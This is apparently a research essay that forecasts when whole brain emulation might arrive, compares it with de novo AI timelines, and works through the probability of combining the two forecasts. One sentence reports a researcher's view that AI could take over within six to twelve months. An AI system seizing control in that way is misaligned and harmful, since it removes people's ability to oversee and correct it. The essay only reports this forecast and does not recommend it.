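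Learning is even harder to emulate. Researchers can measure how a synapse changes in a dish, but nobody knows how well the rules they find there apply to a living brain. The methods that show every synapse destroy the tissue, so researchers can't use them to check the same synapses a week later. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers largely can't track these changes reliably, and no substantial dataset on them exists, even for larval zebrafish.

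Researchers could get round this by growing neurons in dishes, stimulating them in different ways and examining each one afterwards. At about $100 per measurement, a million measurements would cost $100 million and a hundred million would cost $10 billion. Nobody knows which number of measurements is closer to what emulation needs. A million might be enough if each type of neuron follows its own simple rule, but even a hundred million might not be if the rules depend on hormones, sleep and what neighbouring cells are doing.

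Small errors in an emulation's learning rules might not show up in a short test. An emulated accountant with the right wiring but slightly wrong learning rules could pass a five-minute interview and then forget every new client, or slowly become a different person. Most forecasts of "the first emulation" don't specify how long it would have to keep working.

### Forecasts of the first emulation

#### Sandberg's simulation

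Sandberg's 2014 model is the most explicit forecast, with a median of 2064. Its successful runs end when a project can afford to emulate one human brain in real time on a computing budget of $1 million to $1 billion.

In each run, the model first picks how much detail an emulation needs, usually around the level of neurons' detailed electrical behaviour, which determines how powerful the computer must be. It then projects computing power per dollar along an S-shaped curve, which rises quickly and levels off as chips approach physical limits, and finds the year in which the project can afford a powerful enough computer.

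For the other two requirements, Sandberg assumed that serious research on scanning would begin within 30 years and that scanning would then take ten years, give or take ten. He gave the neuroscience a much wider spread, with a standard deviation of 30 years. He admits this part is probably impossible to estimate, because nobody will know what sort of problem it is until they have mostly solved it.

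The result depends heavily on how the model projects computing power. With an older set of data on computers, the median date for the runs that succeed moves to 2059, but 51% of runs never succeed. With a simple exponential curve, the median moves to 2115. That is a delay of half a century, even though the curve never levels off, because it follows the slower long-run trend in computing and misses the faster growth after 2000.

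Computing power was the last requirement to be met in most of Sandberg's original runs, which now looks unrealistic. Zanichelli and colleagues find that the largest AI computing clusters could theoretically run a moderately detailed model of a human brain, though moving data between chips could still slow it down. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* names experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms. If that is right, the median should be earlier than 2064 on Sandberg's other assumptions, but it would depend mostly on his guess about neuroscience, the one he trusts least.

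#### Schons's estimate

Schons's estimates are more recent and less formal, based on technological trends and dozens of conversations with experts. He puts the first human brain emulation in the late 2040s, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, and the first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s, at about a billion. He assumes in both cases that someone first successfully emulates an animal with fewer than a million neurons.

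He calls these budgets and timelines optimistic and says human emulation could easily take 20 to 50 years longer. That would put the first one anywhere from the late 2040s to the late 2090s. People who quote only "the late 2040s" are therefore treating the early end of the range as a median.

Schons expects the first human emulation to be generic, since builders will almost certainly combine data from many brains. How well the emulation would learn is less clear, because the computing estimates in the report he co-wrote leave out lasting changes to synapses and so describe emulations without long-term learning. A forecast for emulated workers should probably be some years later.

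#### Crowd and expert views

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, has a later median. In October 2025, the median estimate from 173 forecasters on its question *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) was November 2073. The title specifies a full emulation but not a price, and Metaculus has a separate question about what the first emulation will cost to run. The date is therefore best read as a forecast of the first successful emulation at any price.

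The Allen Institute's estimate of "a few decades" is consistent with all these dates, but it isn't independent of Schons's. The Institute's article is about the 2025 report, which Anton Arkhipov of the Institute co-wrote. People who build brain models also benefit if their field looks promising, though they presumably know its difficulties better than anyone else.

| Forecast | Date of first human emulation | What counts as success |
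|---|---|---|
| Sandberg | Median 2064, if it ever arrives | One emulation running at human speed, on up to a billion dollars of computing |
| Schons | Late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later | A generic human brain model in a virtual body |
| Metaculus | Median November 2073 | One full emulation, at any price |
| Allen Institute | A few decades from 2026 | A model that behaves as a brain does, for the same reasons |

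These forecasts disagree less than their headline dates suggest, since 2064 and 2073 both fall within Schons's range. They are still weak evidence, because nobody has a track record of predicting brain emulation and all of them rely on a guess about the most important input, how long the neuroscience will take.

More funding could also make human brain emulation arrive sooner. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, and *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* puts worldwide funding for basic neuroscience at roughly $0.5 billion a year. A government that spent tens of billions could buy the microscopes much sooner, but it would have more trouble hiring experienced researchers. It might also scan a human brain before anyone knew which molecules to record.

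### From the first emulation to a cheap one

The first human emulation would probably be far too expensive for ordinary work if it ran on today's computers. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al.) estimates that a human-scale model needs one to three petabytes (one to three million gigabytes) of working memory, mostly to store the current state of more than 100 trillion synapses. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip, has 80 gigabytes, so an emulation would need roughly 10,000 to 40,000 of them. At about $2 per chip per hour, it would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour to run.

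This range assumes efficient software that updates a synapse only when a signal reaches it. Simpler programs update every synapse 10,000 times a second, and an emulation run this way could need several hundred thousand chips. The range also leaves out the extra memory that lasting changes to synapses would require. On the other hand, builders might be able to simplify the neurons, or compress the whole emulation, as with the distilled Ruth.

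The level of detail at which a model has to represent the brain matters most. The 2008 roadmap by Sandberg and Bostrom gave possible computing requirements that differed by a factor of 10<sup>15</sup> depending on that level. If emulation requires simulating individual molecules, an estimate of $80,000 an hour would be far too low.

Forecasters on Metaculus expect a slightly lower cost. In June 2026, their median estimate for one subjective hour was $5,306, with a range from about $90 to $236,000, on the question *If and when the first whole human brain is successfully emulated*. They presumably have 2070s computers in mind, so they must expect either a more detailed model or slower hardware progress than a simple extrapolation suggests.

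At $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, an emulation would cost $40 million to $160 million for a 2,000-hour working year. That is 800 to 3,200 times the cost of a worker paid $50,000 a year. The emulation would meet Muehlhauser's limit of 10,000 times the worker's cost but not Karnofsky's clause about jobs, which requires costs in the human range.

Extra speed would help only a little. The chips have to finish each step of the simulation and exchange results before the next begins. If a step represents a tenth of a millisecond of brain activity, an emulation running at five times human speed has 20 microseconds to complete it. At a hundred times human speed it has one microsecond, which is about how long a message takes to make a round trip between two chips in a cluster. The thousandfold speeds that Hanson imagines would need a very different kind of computer.

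An emulation that cost $40,000 an hour would have to become 1,600 times cheaper to match a $25-an-hour worker. This would take about 13 years if the cost fell threefold every two years, the rate at which peak chip speed has grown, or about 31 years if it fell 1.6-fold every two years, the rate at which memory bandwidth has grown. So if someone emulated a human brain today, emulated workers might not transform the economy until around 2040 or the late 2050s.

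However, the gap could be much shorter if emulation arrives late. Computers will keep getting cheaper while neuroscientists work on the learning rules, so the first emulations might cost less than workers. Sandberg's model includes many runs like this. When scanning or neuroscience was the last requirement to be met, a million dollars could sometimes pay for thousands of emulations at once, and in extreme runs for billions. Sandberg is unsure how seriously to take the extreme runs.

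Which obstacle to brain emulation is overcome last affects how much warning people would get. If it is computing, people will probably see emulated mice first, then a few very expensive human emulations that become cheaper over time. If it is neuroscience, the field could seem stuck for decades and then produce cheap emulated workers within a few years of the first success. The evidence that data is now the main barrier makes this abrupt arrival more likely.

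### How quickly superhuman AI could deliver emulation

Human brain emulation could arrive far earlier than any of these dates if AI much more capable than human scientists comes first. Such AI could probably automate proofreading, design better experiments and write more efficient simulations. But cells would still need time to grow and chemicals would need time to soak into tissue, so human emulation would probably take at least about a year.

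The AI would probably work out the learning rules first. Neurons grown in a dish take one to three months to mature enough for useful experiments. The AI would need at least one batch to find the rules and another to check them, which might take three to six months. If simulating molecules couldn't replace most of the experiments, it might need three or four batches and six to twelve months.

Next, the AI would need to test the whole method on a mouse. This means scanning a brain, building the emulation and comparing its behaviour with that of real mice, which could take two to four months. Skipping this test would be reckless, because scanning destroys the brain. If the AI scanned a human volunteer and then discovered that it had failed to record an important molecule, it couldn't scan that brain again.

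The human scan might take another two to four months. Swelling and staining a single thin section takes four or five days, and adding microscopes wouldn't speed up the chemistry. A human brain contains more than a million cubic millimetres of tissue, and scanning it in three months would require about 64,000 of the fast microscopes described earlier, four times as many as a one-year scan. Factories could build them during the earlier experiments.

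These steps mostly have to happen in order. Together they take about seven months if everything goes well and 20 months if each is slow, not counting serious mistakes. A cautious team might also test the method on monkeys. Checking that an emulation stays sane for a year of its own experience would take at least ten weeks at five times human speed.

A superhuman AI seems unlikely to save much time by finding a shortcut that nobody has thought of, such as a way to read a living brain without cutting it up. Light scatters within a millimetre or two of brain tissue, and magnetic resonance scanners are far too coarse to show a synapse. Any new method would also need testing on real brains.

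Schons is more sceptical about how much AI would help. He expects it to speed up some steps enormously, but doubts that the gains will multiply across a process with dozens of interdependent stages. His argument is strongest for AI that assists human laboratories. An AI that could run thousands of robotic laboratories at once would face fewer delays, but someone would have to build those laboratories first.

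The delay would therefore be at least roughly a year, and could be much longer if nobody made emulation a priority. By then, other AI might be doing most of the work that emulations would have done, leaving curiosity, medicine and the wish to live longer as the main reasons to spend billions on scanning a brain. The Metaculus median of 2073 makes sense only if most of its forecasters expect superhuman AI to arrive late, emulation to remain difficult even with that AI's help, or people to lose interest.

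## Whether emulations or other AI will come first

Inclusive and exclusive forecasts give different dates only if emulations transform the world before de novo AI does. Most people who have forecast the order give emulations only a few per cent chance of coming first. Hanson, the economist who predicts an economy of ems, long argued that emulations would come first. Much of his argument has aged badly, but one part helps explain why emulations now look likely to come second.

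### Hanson's case for emulations

Hanson's argument starts from the slow progress of ordinary, de novo AI. He informally asked AI researchers how far their own subfields had moved towards human-level ability in the previous twenty years, and a typical answer was 5% to 10% of the way. At that rate, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years. He knew that new AI demonstrations were impressing people, but he remembered earlier ones that had seemed just as impressive at the time.

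Hanson's next premise, which Sandberg and Bostrom share, is that emulating a brain doesn't require a theory of intelligence. In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, he told the science journalist John Horgan that emulation is a kind of porting, which means moving software to a machine it wasn't written for. An old game can run on an emulator of its original computer even if nobody remembers how the game works. Hanson guessed that within roughly a century people would have the scanners, cell models and computers to port a mind. He didn't put much weight on the date, and thought ems would reach human level before ordinary AI even if they took many centuries.

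Hanson gave a more general reason when he bet against Joshua Fox, who expected other AI to come first. Bacteria, cities, languages and legal codes have all accumulated a huge number of small adjustments to their surroundings, and it rarely makes sense to redesign such a system from scratch. The human mind is one of the most intricately adapted systems known, and the world economy has adapted to it in turn. A new kind of mind that inherited these adjustments should therefore have a big advantage over one whose makers had to reinvent them.

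If the premises are right, emulations come first and cause the next economic revolution. Hanson suggests that an emulation economy might double every month or faster, compared with about every fifteen years now. Ordinary AI would then arrive quickly too, because faster growth generally comes with faster innovation. Suppose ordinary AI would take three centuries at today's pace, or twenty doublings. If emulations appeared halfway through, the remaining ten doublings would take ten months at one a month.

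Hanson thinks those ten months would still be an era worth studying, since typical ems would run fast enough to live through a century or more during each doubling. But forecasts use calendar years, and on his figures the inclusive and exclusive dates might be only a year or so apart once the em economy was growing at full speed, even if he was right that emulations would come first.

Some critics think ordinary AI would follow ems within hours, because a million of the best researchers could each run at a million times human speed. Hanson replies that running them would cost at least as much as running a trillion ems at human speed, so the em economy would have to grow enormously before anyone could afford it. Adding researchers also brings diminishing returns. In some measured cases, progress grew roughly with the square root of the number of researchers, so a hundred times as many researchers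 would make only about ten times as much progress.

### Copying a brain without understanding it

Engineers have rarely succeeded by copying an animal part by part. They built aircraft without replicating birds, and they may similarly find ways to build intelligent machines long before anyone can reproduce a brain in detail.

Hanson's defenders can reasonably reply that people rode horses and sent messages by pigeon for thousands of years before they had cars or telegraphs, without knowing how muscles work or how pigeons find their way home. Emulation would likewise use the brain as it is. But a rider uses the original horse, while an emulation's builders have to remake the brain out of something else, so they need to know which of its features matter. A programmer who emulates an old computer can look up the fixed list of instructions its chip was designed to follow, but nobody has such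 a list for neurons.

A commenter on the Manifold market *Conditional on no AGI, will a human brain be uploaded before 2053?* has become much more pessimistic about emulation coming before AGI, partly because of an argument by Byrnes. In the commenter's summary, brains evolved rather than being designed, so their parts probably influence one another through many "side channels" that are easy to overlook, and builders would have a very hard time finding them all. Some worm neurons release chemicals outside their synapses, which suggests that Byrnes is right.

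The same comment describes a race that emulation builders would probably lose. To make a working emulation, they have to check their models of all the important parts of the brain, but anyone who reads their results can use a few of those parts in some other kind of AI without waiting for the rest. According to *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, solving almost all of the problems would be great for humanity, but solving between 5% and 95% of them would be quite bad, because the unfinished work would mostly help other AI. The percentages are illustrative, but Flourish, the startup looking for the brain's core algorithm, shows that investors will pay for partial knowledge.

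Some brain research may help other AI less than this. One reader who mostly agreed with the essay thought some projects to map the wiring of whole brains were an exception and would do more good than harm. That seems plausible, since a wiring diagram alone doesn't show how the brain learns, though it also isn't enough to produce an emulation.

Hanson doubts that even a complete emulation would teach AI researchers much. Programmers often learn little from reading other people's tangled code, and he thinks inspecting emulated brains and experimenting on them would speed up ordinary AI development by less than a factor of two.

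The disagreement seems to depend on where the brain's complexity lies. If brains consist of a few kinds of simple parts in a very complicated arrangement, a scanner can capture the arrangement without anyone learning much from it, and emulation could come first. If the parts are complicated, emulation will take longer, and researchers studying them may discover learning rules that other software can use. The trouble researchers have had so far in emulating worms and the way synapses change suggests that the parts are complicated.

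### The speed of de novo AI

These arguments matter less than they used to, because today's leading AI systems were built without brain scans. At the pace Hanson assumed, a typical AI subfield would get only 2.5% to 5% of the way to human ability in a decade. Actual progress has been so much faster that forecasters struggle to keep up with even a few weeks of it.

The Forecasting Research Institute had this problem with its survey of April and May 2026. It asked about a benchmark from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. The benchmark measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, based on how long the tasks would take a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed three weeks later, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a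 preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

Such mistakes have mostly been underestimates of AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with what happened over 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

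Hanson has become less definite about the order since large language models appeared. In a 2023 essay, which *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* discusses, he still expected the economy to start doubling every few months at some point "in the next few centuries", most likely because of AI. But he wrote that this AI might be emulations or something more alien, and elsewhere he added "if they exist" when he mentioned ems. He also pointed out that people have panicked about automation roughly every three decades since the 1930s, and that those who expected machines to take all the jobs soon were wrong each time.

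*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* objects that Hanson has no rule for deciding when a historical trend applies. Nobody would estimate the damage from a huge nuclear bomb from how quickly economies changed in the past, because physics gives a better answer. Hanson replied in the comments that his critic offered no other basis for estimating how fast AI would change. That was reasonable in 2023, but researchers have since started to measure the rate directly.

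In autumn 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. This surprised Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). Less than three months earlier, the chance that AI would be speeding up progress so much by November was less than 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model. They now expect that at some point in 2027 an AI company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

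In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) replies that METR's evidence is only about the automation of AI research. AI could become superhuman at that and still lack the data it needs to master other work. People who expect slow progress usually think mastering other work is the hard step, so the METR result gives them little reason to change their minds. This is a good objection, but it is much weaker than Hanson's original claim, since someone can accept it and still expect de novo AI to transform the economy decades before emulations do.

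The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave much later dates than Lifland and colleagues, although they answered before the METR estimate came out. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts give a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, while the superforecasters' median is 2047. Multiplying the experts' chances by 80% gives rough overall chances of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065.

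Other forecasts fall across the same range. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz also found many sceptics. In a debate described in the *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, the Epoch AI researcher Matthew Barnett expected transformative AI to drive substantial economic growth in 10 to 15 years, while his colleague Ege Erdil expected this to take 30 to 35 years or more.

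If AI automates office work by 2030, emulations have practically no chance of coming first. On the Institute's figures, they might have a real chance, because there is a 40% probability that AGI won't have arrived by 2065, a year after Sandberg's median date for emulation. A forecaster who treated the two forecasts as independent would put the chance of emulations coming first well above a few per cent.

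That would probably be a mistake. Neuroscientists rely on AI to trace neurons and will rely on it more, so if AI progresses more slowly than expected, emulation will take longer too. Sandberg was also forecasting the first emulation, which might be far too expensive to be transformative. De novo AI could also transform the economy before it meets the Institute's demanding definition of AGI.

Language models also expose a gap in Hanson's argument about inheritance. He seems to have been right that a new mind gains a lot by inheriting the detail of human minds. But engineers found they could get much of that detail from the enormous amount of text people had already written, which was far cheaper than scanning brains. The inheritance is incomplete, but this may not matter for most jobs.

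### Bets and forecasts on the order

Hanson has backed his view with an even-odds bet against Fox, which made sense for him only if he thought emulations had at least a 50% chance. They will settle the bet when machines with at least human-level general intelligence first routinely control more computing power than ordinary humans do, counting human brains as computers. Hanson wins if machines based on emulations control more of that power than other machines do. The loser owes the value at that time of $3,000 invested in funds like the S&P 500 when they made the bet.

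Hanson and Fox agreed to judge whether machines are based on an emulation by which end of a scale they are closer to. The scale runs from an emulation of the specific cell connections in a particular person's brain to general algorithms of the kind that AI journals were publishing when they made the bet. Today's language models would presumably count for Fox, since they use general training methods and don't copy the cell connections in anyone's brain. Using computing power as the measure helps Hanson a little, because an emulation would need far more of it than de novo AI doing the same job.

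Hanson's bet with Barnett depends on jobs instead. It comes due when labour force participation in the United States falls below 10%, and the winner depends on whether the automation that replaced people is more em-like or more AGI-like. One advantage is that a few very expensive emulations in a laboratory can't settle it. But if statisticians counted ems as workers, the bet might never come due, even if ems had replaced people and Hanson should have won.

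Barnett asked forecasters on Metaculus the question in *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett on whether ems*. In October 2024, 71 of them gave Hanson a 3% chance of winning. They gave him a 1% chance of winning another bet, that OpenAI's GPT models would earn less than $1 billion from customers before 2025.

Forecasters gave emulations a similar chance on a broader Metaculus question, *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route*, which asks whether the first software as intelligent as a person will be an emulation. In January 2025, the combined forecast of 429 people was 1.5%, with a range from 1% to 3%. By November 2025, the forecast on a related question, whether mind uploading would happen before AGI, stood at 1%.

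These forecasts are rough, because people find it hard to tell a 1% chance from a 3% chance and forecasters get little feedback on questions that may stay open for decades. The forecasts also predate the acceleration of 2026, which should lower the numbers further. Still, the gap between 50% and 3% is far too large to come from rounding.

Metaculus forecasters don't expect emulations soon after AGI either. *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened* (Aldred, 2024) had a forecast of 1% in November 2025. That looks too low if AGI soon leads to AI far more capable than human scientists, which might produce an emulation within a year or two if someone asked it to. The forecast makes more sense if forecasters expect early AGI to be roughly as good as human experts, or expect people to have more urgent uses for it.

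### How emulations could still come first

Emulations could come first if de novo AI stalls. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives a 20% chance that most of the panel won't agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and some of that 20% covers futures in which AI progress stops well short of AGI. Emulation researchers would then have most of a century to catch up. But they would have to develop emulations without much more help from AI than they have now, and they might not solve the hardest problems, such as working out how synapses change in a living brain.

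A deliberate halt would be different, because AI would stop advancing for political reasons while brain research continued. The most detailed proposal for something like this is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project describes the scenario as a recommendation rather than a prediction, but considers it "plausible enough to aim for".

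A ten-year halt to AI development would probably be too short for emulations to come first. Schons's optimistic date for the first human emulation is the late 2040s, and cheap emulated workers could take longer. The halt would have to last until at least about 2050, unless governments let scientists use existing AI to speed up the neuroscience. A treaty that limited large computing clusters to prevent dangerous AI could also unintentionally stop people from running emulations, since each one might need tens of thousands of today's chips.

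Supporters of emulation research sometimes hope that a halt to AI development would give them time to create trustworthy digital researchers, who could then make advanced AI safe. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, most of the value of funding emulation now lies in this narrow scenario. Governments would have to maintain a global moratorium until emulation matured, and emulations would then have to reduce the risk a lot. The memo considers both unlikely, and expects AGI within 20 years and probably within five to ten. It estimates, with a very simple calculation, that a $100 million investment would reduce risk at a rate of about 0.003 percentage points per billion dollars.

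Emulation could also move faster. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work* is a dialogue about the researcher davidad's plan for a crash programme to upload people. Its organiser set it up because the idea seemed "huge if true", which does not mean it is likely to work. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* accepts that emulation would arrive meaningfully sooner if it received the hundreds of billions of dollars that now go to AI, but considers such spending unlikely before AGI. If Lifland and colleagues are roughly right, a crash programme that started now would have little chance of beating de novo AI even with that money, and would probably also need a halt to AI development.

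A forecaster can therefore get a rough estimate by multiplying the chance of a long enough halt or stall by the chance that emulations would transform the world during it. Someone who put these at 10% and 30% would give emulations a 3% chance of coming first, the same as Metaculus forecasters gave Hanson. Someone who thought a halt until 2060 was a serious possibility could reasonably give them a chance several times higher.

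## How including emulations changes the forecast date

Counting emulations as transformative AI can bring a forecast date forward by decades or leave it unchanged. The effect depends mostly on how likely cheap emulations are to arrive before de novo AI. Someone who expects de novo AI in the 2030s can ignore emulations without getting the median wrong, but if they expected it to take a century, ignoring emulations would make their median too late.

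### The earlier of two dates

The inclusive date is the earlier of two dates, the one when de novo AI transforms the world and the one when emulations do. Let *A* be the chance that de novo AI has done so by a given year, and *E* the chance that emulations have. The easiest way to combine them is to work out the chance that neither has happened. If the two are independent, meaning that news about one wouldn't change the odds of the other, this is (1 − *A*)(1 − *E*). The inclusive chance is whatever remains:

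inclusive chance = 1 − (1 − *A*)(1 − *E*)

If *A* is the probability of de novo AI by a given date, *E* is the probability of emulations by that date, and the two are independent, the probability of at least one is *A* + *E* − *AE*. Subtracting *AE* is necessary because *A* + *E* counts twice the futures in which both arrive. Emulations therefore add *E*(1 − *A*) to the forecast. A 20% chance of emulations adds ten percentage points if de novo AI has a 50% chance, but only two points if de novo AI has a 90% chance.

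Even if the two technologies aren't independent, the inclusive chance is at least the larger of *A* and *E*, and at most *A* + *E* or 1, whichever is smaller. It equals the larger of *A* and *E* if the less likely technology arrives only in futures where the other one does too, and it equals *A* + *E* if the two never both arrive by the year in question. With chances of 50% and 20%, the inclusive chance is therefore between 50% and 70%, and it is 60% if the technologies are independent.

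*E* has to be the chance of emulations that transform the world, not of the first emulation at any price.

### If de novo AI arrives soon

If de novo AI has a median date of 2036 and emulations have no chance of transforming the world before 2045, including emulations leaves the median at 2036. The probability curves with and without emulations are identical until 2045, however likely emulations become later and whether or not the two technologies are independent.

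De novo AI might have a 90% chance of arriving by 2060, and emulations a 20% chance. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one arrives by then is 1 − 0.10 × 0.80, or 92%, so including emulations adds only two percentage points even then.

Including emulations moves the late end of the forecast slightly earlier. Suppose the yearly chance of de novo AI stays constant from 2026, with a median of 2036, and the cumulative chance of emulations rises steadily from zero in 2045 to 20% in 2060. A forecast that excludes emulations then reaches 90% in about 2059, and one that includes them reaches it in about 2057. Someone who publishes only a median can ignore this difference.

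Including emulations moves the median more if de novo AI takes until mid-century. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave AGI a chance of roughly 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which implies a median of about 2057. Sandberg's model gives emulation a 20% chance by 2053 and 40% by 2064, counting runs in which it never arrives as failures. If the experts meant de novo AI and the two forecasts are independent, the median date for either technology to arrive is about 2051, based on straight lines between the published points.

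Those six years are probably an overestimate, because Sandberg was forecasting the first emulation. If emulations needed another ten years to become cheap enough to transform the economy, the inclusive median would be about 2054, only three years earlier than the exclusive one.

### If de novo AI is slow

A sceptic might think, much as Hanson used to, that emulation is the easier problem, and give de novo AI a median of 100 years from now and transformative emulations a median of 60. If we assume for simplicity that each has a constant yearly chance of arriving until it arrives, that chance is about 0.7% for de novo AI and 1.1% for emulations.

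The chance that de novo AI hasn't arrived after *t* years is (1/2)<sup>*t*/100</sup>, because it halves every century. For emulations it is (1/2)<sup>*t*/60</sup>. If the two are independent, the chance that neither has arrived is the product:

(1/2)<sup>*t*/100 + *t*/60</sup> = (1/2)<sup>*t*/37.5</sup>

The inclusive median is therefore 37.5 years, much earlier than either separate median. By then, de novo AI has only a 23% chance of having arrived and emulations a 35% chance, but the chance that at least one of them has arrived is 50%.

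In any short period, the chances of emulations and de novo AI arriving are in the ratio 1/60 to 1/100, or five to three. Emulations therefore have a 62.5% chance of arriving first.

For this sceptic, including emulations brings the median date forward by at least 40 years, however the two technologies are connected. The chance of getting at least one of them can't be lower than the chance of emulations alone, so the inclusive median can't be later than 60 years. It also can't be earlier than about 31 years, which is when the two separate chances add up to 50%.

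A constant yearly chance of emulations is less realistic than a delayed one, since nobody will produce cheap emulated workers next year. If emulations instead have no chance of arriving for 20 years and a constant yearly chance after that, with their median still at 60 years, the inclusive median is about 43 years. That is still less than half the exclusive forecast.

### Four ways to exclude emulations

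The sceptic's exclusive median of 100 years depends on what she means by excluding emulations. Suppose she forecasts the arrival of de novo AI, and emulations transform the world in year 30. She could treat that future in at least four ways, which give very different dates.

A forecaster could estimate how long de novo AI would have taken without brain emulations, which gives a median of 100 years.

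A forecaster who is pessimistic about AI could count only the futures in which de novo AI arrives before emulations. Her median is then 37.5 years, because de novo AI usually has to arrive early to come first. In most futures where it would have taken a century, emulations arrive before it, so those futures are excluded. If each technology has a constant yearly chance of arriving, the date of the first arrival is independent of which technology arrives first. This median is therefore exactly the same as the inclusive one, which counts whichever technology comes first.

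The median among futures where de novo AI comes first can even be earlier than the inclusive median. If emulations have no chance for the first 20 years, as in the variation above, it is about 31 years, compared with an inclusive median of 43. The usual rule that an inclusive forecast is never later than an exclusive one doesn't apply here, because the two forecasts cover different sets of futures.

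She could also keep the futures in which emulations come first but count them as futures in which de novo AI never transforms the world. The chance of transformative de novo AI then reaches about 19% after 37.5 years and levels off at 37.5%. It never reaches 50%, so the forecast has no median date.

Finally, she could forecast when de novo AI will arrive, even if emulations transform the world first. If emulated researchers always build it within two years, it arrives no more than two years after the inclusive date, so its median is between 37.5 and 39.5 years. If they take 20 years, except when other researchers build it sooner, the median is 50 years. A forecast that is "exclusive" in this sense therefore depends heavily on how fast emulated researchers work.

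| What "excluding emulations" means | Median for de novo AI | What happens to a forecasting question if emulations come first |
|---|---|---|
| Imagine a world without emulations | 100 years | Nobody can resolve it, because nobody can observe that world |
| Keep only futures in which de novo AI comes first | 37.5 years | It becomes void, and forecasters get their stakes back |
| Count futures in which emulations come first as "never" | None, since the chance stops at 37.5% | It resolves negatively |
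| Keep waiting for de novo AI | 37.5 to 39.5 years | It stays open |

The sceptic holds the same beliefs about the technology in every row. A forecaster who publishes a date that excludes emulations should therefore explain what happens to that date if emulations come first.

Medical statisticians face a similar problem, called competing risks, when they study cancer deaths among patients who may die of heart disease first. They can estimate how many patients would die of cancer if nobody had heart disease, which is like assuming that emulations never arrive. They can also estimate how many will actually die of cancer, given that heart disease will kill some patients first. The second number is lower, and a hospital needs it to decide how many cancer beds to buy. The inclusive forecast corresponds to deaths from any cause.

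Estimating cancer deaths in a world without heart disease is difficult because the two risks may be connected. A smoker who dies of a heart attack, for example, might also have been unusually likely to get cancer. Records of when and why patients died are not enough to determine how strong the connection was. Forecasters estimating when de novo AI would arrive without emulations are in a worse position, because they will see only one history and can't compare thousands of patients. The analogy is also imperfect, since a dead patient can't get cancer later but de novo AI can still arrive after emulations.

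A global catastrophe is another competing risk, because it could prevent both technologies. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) surveyed 67 people about when computer systems capable of subjective experience would exist, a category that could include conscious emulations. In their written answers, the obstacle they mentioned most often was a catastrophe happening first. Any respondents who ignored that possibility were forecasting a world without catastrophes, while the rest were forecasting what will actually happen. The survey's averages mix these two kinds of forecast, and a forecast of transformative AI can easily have the same flaw.

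### When the technologies affect each other

De novo AI and emulation aren't independent, since both need computers and each could help or hinder the other. There is a version of the formula that is exact whatever the connection:

inclusive chance = *A* + (1 − *A*) × *E*\*

Here *E*\* is the chance that emulations have transformed the world by a given year, assuming that de novo AI has not. A forecaster who uses it has to estimate how well brain research would have gone in a world where AI has fallen short of expectations.

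Including emulations moves the forecast date less when the same setbacks can delay both emulation and de novo AI. If chips stop getting cheaper, for example, both would suffer. Suppose there is a 50% chance of fast progress in computing, in which case de novo AI has an 80% chance of arriving by some year and emulations have a 40% chance. If progress is slow, de novo AI has a 20% chance and emulations have none. The overall chances are then 50% for de novo AI and 20% for emulations. If the two are independent given the speed of progress, the chance that at least one arrives is 88% in the fast case and 20% in the slow case, which averages to 54%. Treating them as independent overall would give 60%, so emulations add four percentage points instead of ten.

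AI that helps neuroscientists has a similar effect. The extreme case is superhuman AI that builds emulations itself. Several answers in *Futures with Digital Minds* touch on this, including the suggestion that AGI would make digital minds much easier to create. Emulations built this way can't change the inclusive date, because de novo AI has already arrived. Suppose de novo AI has a 90% chance by 2060 and emulations have a 60% chance, but AI builds the emulations in nearly all the futures that have them. If only one percentage point of the 60 lies in futures without de novo AI, the inclusive chance is 91%. Treating the two as independent would give 96%.

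Emulations matter more to the forecast if they could succeed when de novo AI does not. If governments banned advanced AI but allowed brain research, for example, emulations would be most likely to succeed in the futures without de novo AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that progress or stagnation in deep learning may not affect emulation symmetrically, because emulation has different bottlenecks. A shortage of training data could stop language models from improving without slowing the microscopy used to scan brains.

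The two technologies would also compete for chips. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* gives a central estimate of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips to run one emulation, and uses a projected world stock equivalent to 40 million H100s at the end of 2026. That stock could run 2,000 emulations, and 1% of it could run 20. An emulation industry would need far more or far better chips before it could transform the economy, and it would have to outbid AI companies for them.

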